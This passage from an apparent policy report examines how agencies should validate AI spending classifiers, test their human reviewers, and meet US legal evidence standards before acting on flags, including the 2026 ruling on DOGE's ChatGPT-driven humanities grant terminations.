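Berger and colleagues recommend going further and never showing reviewers the AI's answer. One person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides if they disagree. This was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, but the AI in these datasets was right 77 percent of the time. Compared with showing advice, separate judgments gained about 10 points when the AI was right and lost about 12 when it was wrong, so they are more accurate overall only if the AI is right more than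 about half the time. For flags with 15 percent precision, the method would probably do worse than showing advice, because the AI's answer counts as one of the votes and would usually be wrong.

### When people and models do better together

Even given these experiments, reviewers may do better with a model than without one. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to gather and combine results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, but their 2024 review, which covered mostly older kinds of AI, found the same pattern.

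That earlier review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), also found that the result depended on who was better at the task. Combinations beat the better of the two when people alone outperformed the AI, and did worse when the AI alone outperformed people. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports the gain as 0.46 standard deviations and the loss as 0.54. A reviewer with the full file should outperform a classifier given a summary, so combining them could beat either alone, but a reviewer with only the summary lacks that advantage.

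A study of radiologists provides direct evidence for giving reviewers the full file. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of what they already knew.

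The strongest favorable result comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which some workers had an algorithm's support when deciding which cases to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21 percent. The trial is unusually good evidence because it measured harm to children instead of agreement with the algorithm. It supports using a model to choose what to investigate, since an investigation can still reveal that the model was wrong, but it is much weaker evidence about asking an official to approve a cancellation.

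Reviewers can also reject good advice. The Illinois CPA Society (2026) describes experiments in which auditors received advice from a specialist who relied either heavily or lightly on AI but always reached the same conclusion. Auditors who first thought about their weakest skills tended to discount the advice that relied heavily on AI. The effect disappeared when auditors first thought about their strongest skills. A high rejection rate may therefore reflect reviewers' attitude to AI rather than the quality of the flags.

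### Measuring the review

An agency can test its reviewers much as it tests its classifier. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026), an article in a journal for government accountants, argues that pilots and audits should examine both the model's accuracy and how fraud examiners use its output. An agency can learn most of what it needs to know about its reviewers from four measurements.

**Seeded errors.** The agency takes awards that full audits have found to be sound, attaches false flags with plausible explanations, and mixes them into the ordinary queue. Reviewers know that the queue contains tests but not which files they are. The set should include wrong amounts, missing pages and misapplied exemptions, with a separate score for each, because the emissions experiment found large differences between types of error. It should also include correct flags on awards known to be bad, to identify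 reviewers who reject every flag. Someone has to remove the test files before letters go to recipients. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 seeded errors, the margin of error on that 60% catch rate is about 10 percentage points.

The caseworker experiment could measure the chatbot's effect because its control group saw no suggestions. An agency can do the same by randomly dividing 400 flagged awards into two groups of 200. In the first group, reviewers see the flag and explanation with each file. In the second, they see only the file, mixed with unflagged awards so that they can't guess which were flagged. Suppose they judge 190 awards in the first group to be bad and 40 in the second. The files in the two groups are alike on average, so the difference of 75 percentage points comes from showing reviewers the flag and explanation.

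Logs of the time spent on each file can prove that a review was too short, for instance if someone approved a 200-page contract in 90 seconds, but not that it was careful. Gosciak and colleagues found that caseworkers took a median of 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 without, and Beck and colleagues found that workers spent as long on items they got wrong as on those they got right. Review time is also easy to plan for. At two hours each, two people could review 2,000 flagged contracts in about a year.

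The **overturn rate** is the share of flags that reviewers reject. A low rate could mean either that the flags are good or that the reviewers approve everything. Comparing the rate with the classifier's precision shows which is true.

Reviewers may overturn few flags because they miss the classifier's errors, so a low overturn rate doesn't prove that the classifier is accurate. Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 flags and overturn 50, and officials present this as proof that the classifier is 95 percent right. If a random sample, checked blind against the full files, has shown that precision is 15 percent, about 850 of the flags are false. Even if all 50 overturned flags were false, the reviewers caught only about 6 percent of the false flags and upheld the other 800. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because even if precision were really 20 percent, they would have caught at most 50 of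 800 false flags.

Before blaming the reviewers, the agency should check that they used the same definition and the same records as the people who measured precision. If the reviewers had only summaries, the agency should give them the files. It can also send 100 of the upheld flags to independent reviewers. If the original review is failing, they should find that most of those awards are sound.

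A high overturn rate doesn't prove that review is working either. If 85 percent of the flags are false, reviewers who rejected 85 percent at random would overturn the right number, but only about 15 percent of the flags they upheld would be correct. The seeded files, both sound and bad, would reveal this problem.

The next table shows how much review could improve the 1,000 flags if reviewers never rejected a correct one. As an illustration, the second and third rows use the lowest and highest catch rates from the emissions experiment.

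| Share of false flags caught | Overturn rate | False flags upheld | Precision of upheld flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5% | 800 | 16% |
| 31% | 26% | 586 | 20% |
| 82% | 70% | 153 | 50% |
| 94% | 80% | 50 | 75% |

With the earlier cost figures, canceling an award makes sense only if the flag is at least 75 percent likely to be right. Reviewers would therefore have to catch about 94 percent of the false flags to justify canceling the awards whose flags they upheld. If the classifier's precision were higher, at 50 percent, they would need to catch only two-thirds.

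## Evidence needed before acting on a flag

A flag is enough to start a desk review, but rarely enough for anything else. Even an agency that knows the precision of its flags knows little about any one recipient. US rules on withholding and recovering public money mostly require evidence of what a particular recipient did, with more required as the consequences grow. An agency's options, from mildest to most severe, are to review the file at a desk, ask for documents, hold payments, disallow a cost, terminate the award, debar the recipient from future awards, or refer the case for prosecution.

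### Reading files and requesting documents

Officials need no proof to read their own agency's files, and little to ask a recipient for documents. Most federal grants come under the Uniform Guidance (2 CFR 200), which gives the awarding agency, its inspector general and GAO access to a recipient's records about the award. Recipients generally have to keep those records for three years after their final financial report. Access to a contractor's records depends on the contract. The government can usually examine cost records if it reimburses the contractor's costs, but it has much weaker rights if it buys a commercial product at a fixed price.

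A good request can be answered with documents, so an honest recipient knows what would settle the matter. An example is "send the delivery receipts for these three invoices." A recipient asked to show that an award "is not wasteful" has to guess what evidence would be enough.

Government auditors who want to turn the documents into a finding follow the Yellow Book, which requires sufficient, appropriate evidence. Evidence is sufficient if there is enough of it to persuade a knowledgeable person that the finding is reasonable. It is appropriate if it is relevant, valid and reliable. A large volume of evidence does not make up for poor quality, so an auditor can't strengthen a weak case by noting that the classifier also flagged 5,000 other awards. Auditors must also assess the reliability of any computer-generated information.

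Suppose a classifier flags a contract for hospital lifts. An auditor who then checks the invoices might develop the four elements of a finding like this:

| Element | What the auditor establishes |
|---|---|
| Criteria | The contract allows payment only for lifts that the vendor has delivered |
| Condition | The agency paid for 40 lifts, but the receipts show 25 |
| Cause | A clerk approved the invoice without asking for a receipt |
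| Effect | The agency overpaid $150,000, for 15 lifts at $10,000 each |

The auditor examined the contract because of the flag, but the flag is not part of the finding. The receipts would still show 25 lifts even if the classifier turned out to be unreliable.

The Yellow Book applies to auditors, not the officials who manage awards, so a contracting officer can act without a finding in this form. The four elements are still a good way to check whether an agency has a case or only a suspicion.

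### Holding payments

Medicare and Medicaid have an unusually low standard for stopping payments. Under Medicare's rules, CMS may suspend payments to a health provider over a "credible allegation of fraud" after consulting the health department's inspector general. An allegation can come from any source and is credible if it has "indicia of reliability". The rules list claims data mining as one source, so a model's flag could start the process.

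Under Medicaid's rules, a state must carefully review the allegations, facts and evidence in each case. If it finds a credible allegation of fraud and an investigation is pending, it must suspend payments to the provider unless it has good cause not to, for example because the provider is the only source of an essential service in its community. A state that suspended payments to every provider its classifier flagged would skip this review.

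Neither program defines reliability as a percentage. A flag with 15 percent precision might prompt a reviewer to compare a provider's bills with its staff records. If those records show that a nurse billed for 30 hours of visits in one day, the state has a much more reliable allegation, which the provider can answer.

Providers have limited protection once their payments are suspended. In fraud cases, CMS can suspend payments without warning. The provider may send a rebuttal but can't appeal the suspension. CMS must reconsider the suspension every 180 days and normally has to end it after 18 months, except in some cases still before the inspector general or the Justice Department. Under Medicaid, the state must normally notify the provider within five days of stopping payment, but law enforcement can have the notice delayed for up to 90 days. These rules let agencies stop payments quickly,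 and an honest provider may run out of cash before anyone decides the case.

The standard for grants is stricter. Under 2 CFR 200, an agency generally may not withhold payment for allowable costs during an award unless the recipient has broken the award's terms or owes the government an overdue debt. Suspicion of a breach is not enough. An agency that has concerns but no proof can instead impose specific conditions, such as reimbursing costs only after seeing receipts. It must tell the recipient why it imposed them and how to get them lifted.

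### Recovering money and ending awards

To disallow a cost, an agency must identify the cost and the requirement it fails to meet. Costs charged to a grant must be necessary, reasonable and adequately documented, among other requirements. An auditor who doubts a cost reports it as a "questioned cost", which is not yet an improper payment. The agency may ask for more documents before it issues a management decision, which states whether it upholds the finding, why, and what the recipient has to do. The decision must also describe any appeal process.

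Agencies can terminate a grant for noncompliance or, if the award's terms and the law allow it, because the grant no longer serves the program's goals or the agency's priorities. Terminating for noncompliance requires evidence about the recipient's conduct, while terminating over priorities requires a lawful priority and a fair reading of what the award is for. Confusing the two grounds is unfair to recipients, because a grantee does not break a rule when its subject falls out of favor.

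An agency that ends a grant must give the recipient written notice with its reasons. If the reason is noncompliance, it must also let the recipient object and submit information. The right to object is less certain when the agency's only reason is a change of priorities. In August 2025 an executive order directed OMB to revise its grant guidance to let agencies end discretionary grants for convenience. Officials therefore need to check both the current rules and the terms of the award.

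The evidence the government needs to end a contract depends on the grounds for ending it. It can end most contracts for its own convenience without proving that the contractor did anything wrong, though it usually has to pay for the work done and the costs of stopping. Courts rarely intervene unless officials acted in bad faith or clearly abused their discretion. Ending a contract for default requires proof that the contractor failed to perform, and a contractor who disputes it can go to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims. A convenience termination based on a false flag may therefore be legal but still a mistake, for example if it cuts off a service that a hospital needs.

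### Debarment and prosecution

Debarment excludes a person or company from new federal awards, usually for up to three years. It is meant to protect the government, not to punish. An agency can also suspend a recipient from new awards during an investigation or proceeding, which is different from suspending payments.

A suspension requires "adequate evidence", which 2 CFR 180 defines as information that supports a reasonable belief that "a particular act or omission has occurred". The official must also conclude that immediate action is necessary to protect the public interest. A flag that marks an award as suspicious does not meet the definition of adequate evidence, even if the flag is very likely to be right, because it does not identify a particular act or omission.

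Debarment requires a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the facts are more likely true than not. A criminal conviction or civil judgment establishes the cause for debarment. Otherwise the agency has the burden of proof, and the recipient gets notice, 30 days to respond and, if important facts are in real dispute, a fact-finding proceeding. The official must also consider whether the recipient can be trusted now, so a company that has fired the manager responsible and repaid the money may avoid debarment.

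Inspectors general must report to the attorney general when they have reasonable grounds to believe someone has broken federal criminal law. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors should bring charges only if they believe the admissible evidence will probably be enough to convict. To get a conviction, they must prove every element of the crime beyond a reasonable doubt, including the required state of mind. The government can also sue under the False Claims Act, where the standard is a preponderance of the evidence, but it still has to prove that the defendant acted knowingly or recklessly. A classifier validated on improper payments provides no evidence of the defendant's state of mind, because its reference labels never recorded intent.

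### The humanities-grant ruling

On May 7, 2026, McMahon ruled that the mass termination of humanities grants was unlawful on three grounds. The first was that DOGE had no authority to end the grants. Congress gave that power to the endowment's chairperson, but McMahon found that DOGE made the decisions. The government cited the priorities clause in 2 CFR 200, but that clause applies only "to the extent authorized by law" and gives DOGE no power to terminate anything.

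The second ground was the First Amendment. The grants paid for private scholarship rather than the government's own message, so officials could not cancel them because of the views they expressed. McMahon found that DOGE had canceled grants because it associated them with DEI or with the Biden administration.

The third ground was equal protection. Before using ChatGPT, Fox had searched the grant descriptions for "Detection Codes" such as "Tribal", "Immigrants" and "Gay". ChatGPT's explanations also often relied on race, religion or sex. For example, it answered "Yes" for discussions about the service of Chinese American veterans but "No" for a program in which veterans in West Texas read war literature. McMahon treated this as a distinction based on race. An evaluator who compared the labels on similar awards could have found the same problem before anyone lost a grant.

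The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination. McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE chose the tool, wrote the prompt and adopted the answers, so for constitutional purposes the classifications were the government's own. The government could not name one case in which Fox had read ChatGPT's reason, disagreed with it and kept the grant.

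The notices gave recipients nothing specific to contest. One version told each grantee the grant no longer fit the agency's needs and "materially fails to comply" with its terms, although nobody had made findings about that grantee's compliance. It did not mention DEI or ChatGPT, and it claimed that exceptional circumstances made the usual notification process impossible. DOGE staff drafted and sent the notices, and the acting chairman testified that he had not typed the signature above his name.

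#### The missing record

When the plaintiffs sued, the government produced 27 documents as the complete record of its decision. None of them contained selection criteria, identified who had applied any, or mentioned generative AI. After McMahon ordered a fuller search, the government produced about 3,700 more documents, including the first evidence that DOGE had used ChatGPT. McMahon found that the government had misrepresented the original record as complete.

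An agency that keeps the prompt, the model version, every answer and each reviewer's reasons can show a court how it reached a decision. It needs mostly the same records to reproduce a validation test. Without them, an official who had good reasons for acting may be unable to prove it, because courts judge an agency's action by the reasons it had at the time, not by reasons its lawyers offer later.

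#### What the ruling left open

The ruling would have been the same if the DEI classifier had been perfectly accurate, although McMahon mocked several of its labels, including those on a whaling museum and on recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. McMahon wrote that it "did not matter whether the characterization was correct", because the label marked a grant for termination either way. The ruling does not set a minimum precision for government classifiers or forbid agencies from using them.

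The accuracy of the method would have mattered more to another claim, brought under the Administrative Procedure Act, that the terminations were arbitrary because nobody considered the grants individually. The Act requires agencies to examine the relevant data and explain their decisions. McMahon did not decide this claim because the plaintiffs had already won the relief they wanted on other grounds, and recent Supreme Court orders had left it unclear whether a district court could hear such claims about grants. It remains an open question how much testing an agency must do before it relies on a model's labels.

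McMahon ordered the government to rescind the termination notices but did not order it to pay the grants. The endowment may still end individual grants on lawful grounds, and recipients may need a separate case in the Court of Federal Claims to enforce a right to payment. In August 2026, an appeals court similarly ruled against the mass freeze on Biden-era grants but said that agencies can't be forced to pay them out (Guillén, 2026, *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants*). Because a recipient can win in court and still not get the money, there is strong reason to get the evidence right before ending an award.

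The ruling comes from one trial court, and other judges may disagree with it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases, lists the authors' part of the litigation as ongoing in its entry *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. ACLS is separately appealing McMahon's earlier dismissal of its claims over closed offices and eliminated programs, but those claims do not concern ChatGPT's labels.

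### Flags that point to an audit report

A classifier is much easier to check if it reads documents that already contain findings. In May 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) launched its Audit Enforcement and Risk Oversight (AERO) initiative, which uses AI tools to analyze at least five years of "single audits" from all 50 states. Any state, local government, nonprofit or university that spends $1 million or more in federal money in a year must have one. HHS said its first results showed serious control problems, some of which had lasted five years or more, and hundreds of grantees that had not submitted required audits.

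If the tool flags a state for having the same problem for four years, an official can open the four reports and check whether that is true. The state can check the same reports and point to any page where the auditor recorded a correction, so neither side has to argue about what the model's "waste" label means.

The tool might still treat two different problems under one heading as a repeat finding, or miss a later report that the state fixed the problem. Finding late audits mainly requires comparing dates, which a simple rule can do, but a grantee that looks late may have an extension, which HHS grants in extraordinary circumstances such as declared disasters. A finding may also be unresolved because a federal agency has not acted. Agencies are supposed to issue a management decision within six months after the federal clearinghouse accepts an audit report, so officials should check whether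 the agency or the grantee must act next before they blame the grantee.

HHS published no error rate when it announced the initiative, but it could measure one with little work. Suppose reviewers open the reports behind 200 randomly chosen "repeat finding" flags and confirm 170. The estimated precision is then 85 percent, with a margin of error of about 5 points. To measure recall, reviewers would also need to check a random sample of unflagged audits.

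Even a correct flag may not justify much action. Single audits report problems as different as ineligible recipients and late reports. A weakness in internal controls means that errors could go unnoticed, but it doesn't mean that anyone stole money. Auditors also choose which programs to examine partly by size and risk, so a program may have no findings because nobody tested it.

These limits matter because the remedies HHS listed for grantees that do not address their findings range from withheld payments and disallowed costs to termination and debarment. HHS also promised to work with grantees that cooperate, and doing so first would give it the grantee's reply before it chooses a remedy. Someone also has to read the findings to tell which response fits, because the tool can find both four years of late reports, which might justify closer monitoring, and four years of payments to ineligible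 people, which might justify recovering the money.

### Federal rules for high-impact AI

Agencies also have duties that apply to the AI tool itself. OMB issued memorandum M-25-21 on April 3, 2025, the day after DOGE sent most of the humanities terminations. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as people's rights or their access to important government services. The memorandum gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for these systems and required them to stop using any that did not comply.

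| Minimum practice | What it could mean for a spending classifier |
|---|---|
| Test before deployment | Measure errors on the agency's own awards |
| Assess the impact | Record the purpose, the quality of the data and the likely harm from false flags |
| Monitor continuously | Retest after model updates and on a schedule |
| Train the people who use it | Teach reviewers how the tool fails |
| Provide human oversight | Give reviewers the full file and the power to reject a flag |
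| Offer remedies or appeals | Let recipients contest a decision that relied on a flag |
| Consult users and the public | Ask recipients about the rubric before using it |

The right-hand column is an interpretation. The memorandum sets no minimum precision. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing, and small pilots can be exempt. The pilot exemption is reasonable for silent running, where nobody acts on the flags, but less so for a pilot that stops real payments.

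The phrase "principal basis" leaves the biggest gap, because an agency can say that its officials make every decision and that the flag is only one input. The controlled review test can check that claim. If reviewers who see the flags judge far more awards to be bad than reviewers who don't, the flags are driving the decisions, regardless of the agency's policy. An agency that wants to treat its classifier as low-impact should have to show that this difference is small.

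GAO's AI Accountability Framework, published in 2021, guides agencies and their auditors in examining AI systems. Its four parts cover governance, data, performance and monitoring. Thomas told Congress that it includes practices for ensuring that data are reliable and suited to their purpose. An auditor following it would have had good reason to ask why the Veterans Affairs tool took values from old contract files. Under the monitoring section, agencies should decide in advance how much a model's behavior may drift. The framework predates ChatGPT, so it offers no specific test for reworded prompts or hidden instructions. It is still useful because it leads auditors to request documents, which can reveal that an agency has never measured its error rate.

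### Why precision does not prove a case

A flag alone does not justify debarment, even if the classifier's precision is above 50 percent and the standard of proof is a preponderance of the evidence, which means "more likely than not". Suppose an agency debars 100 companies solely because a classifier with 90 percent precision flagged them. The agency knows in advance that about ten of them did nothing wrong. Those ten face the same evidence as the other 90, and they have nothing to rebut, because the agency has not alleged that they did anything in particular.

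The overall precision of 90 percent may not apply to a given company. Suppose 1,000 flags include 800 based on complete files, of which 780 are right, and 200 based on files with missing pages, of which 120 are right. Precision is 90 percent overall, but 97.5 percent for the complete files and 60 percent for the others. A company whose file is missing pages could fairly object to the 90 percent figure. It could also belong to a smaller group with even lower precision, such as new vendors whose files are missing pages. If the company produces a signed delivery receipt, all of these averages become irrelevant.

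Courts hear eyewitnesses even though they make mistakes, but a witness describes what the defendant did, and the defense can question the witness about it. A classifier's average precision would be the same whatever the flagged company had done. The flag itself is some evidence about the case, because it depends on the company's documents. The agency should therefore find the passage that caused the flag and show it to the company. Its case then depends on that passage, since the flag's track record can't make up for a passage that doesn't prove the point.

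Agencies use statistics to set repayment amounts. The health department's inspector general, for example, estimated VNS Health's overpayments from 100 of its claims. Reviewers had read each of those claims and found overpayments before the inspector general estimated the total.

### Minimum evidence for each action

The two tables below list the proposed minimum evidence for each action. They combine the legal standards with the validation methods but are not a statement of law, and an agency must meet any stricter rule that applies. The first table covers individual cases.

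| Action | Evidence about this award | Notice and appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Desk review | The flag and the passage behind it | None, provided the recipient has to do nothing |
| Request for documents | A question that the agency's own records leave open | A letter with the question, the reason and enough time to reply |
| Payment hold | A record that conflicts with a particular claim or award term | Prompt written reasons, a chance to rebut them, and a date by which the agency must justify the hold again |
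| Disallowed cost | The requirement, the payment that broke it and the amount | The proposed finding before the decision, then an appeal to someone who did not make it |
| Termination | A documented breach that milder steps did not fix, or a conflict between the full award and a lawful written priority | Reasons specific to the award, disclosure of any flag the agency used, and an appeal before the money goes elsewhere |
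| Debarment | A particular act, proved more likely than not, and a present risk to the government | Formal notice, access to the record, and fact-finding where facts are in dispute |
| Prosecution | Admissible proof of every element of the offense | Criminal procedure, including any disclosure of the classifier's records that the law requires |

The second table covers the classifier and its reviewers. Precision here means the lower end of its confidence interval, measured on the cases that remain just before the agency acts. The percentages come from the invented costs used earlier to set thresholds, so each agency has to replace them with its own.

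| Action | Precision | Recall sample | Stability test | Review test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk review | Above 2% | Random unflagged awards, to learn what the screen misses | Share of flags that change on a rerun | None yet |
| Request for documents | Above 7% | Same sample, kept up to date | Flag survives reworded prompts, or a person confirms the question | Spot checks that the question was really open |
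| Payment hold | Above 5% for a university, 67% for a small shelter | Recall compared between groups of recipients | Repeated after every model update | Seeded false flags, with the catch rate published |
| Disallowed cost | Above the break-even point for a wrongful demand | Needed before claiming that other recipients are clean | Same, with unstable flags marked in the file | Second reviewer rechecks a sample without seeing the flag |
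| Termination | Above 75% | Check for similar awards that escaped a flag | Same, plus comparison of near-identical awards | Independent recheck of upheld flags against full files |
| Debarment or prosecution | No figure counts as proof | Kept on record, to answer claims of selective treatment | Exact prompt, model version and outputs preserved | Investigators establish the facts without relying on the flag |

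Under these minimums, the Veterans Affairs contract for ceiling lifts would have gone no further than a desk review, because the full contract was enough to resolve the only question behind the flag.
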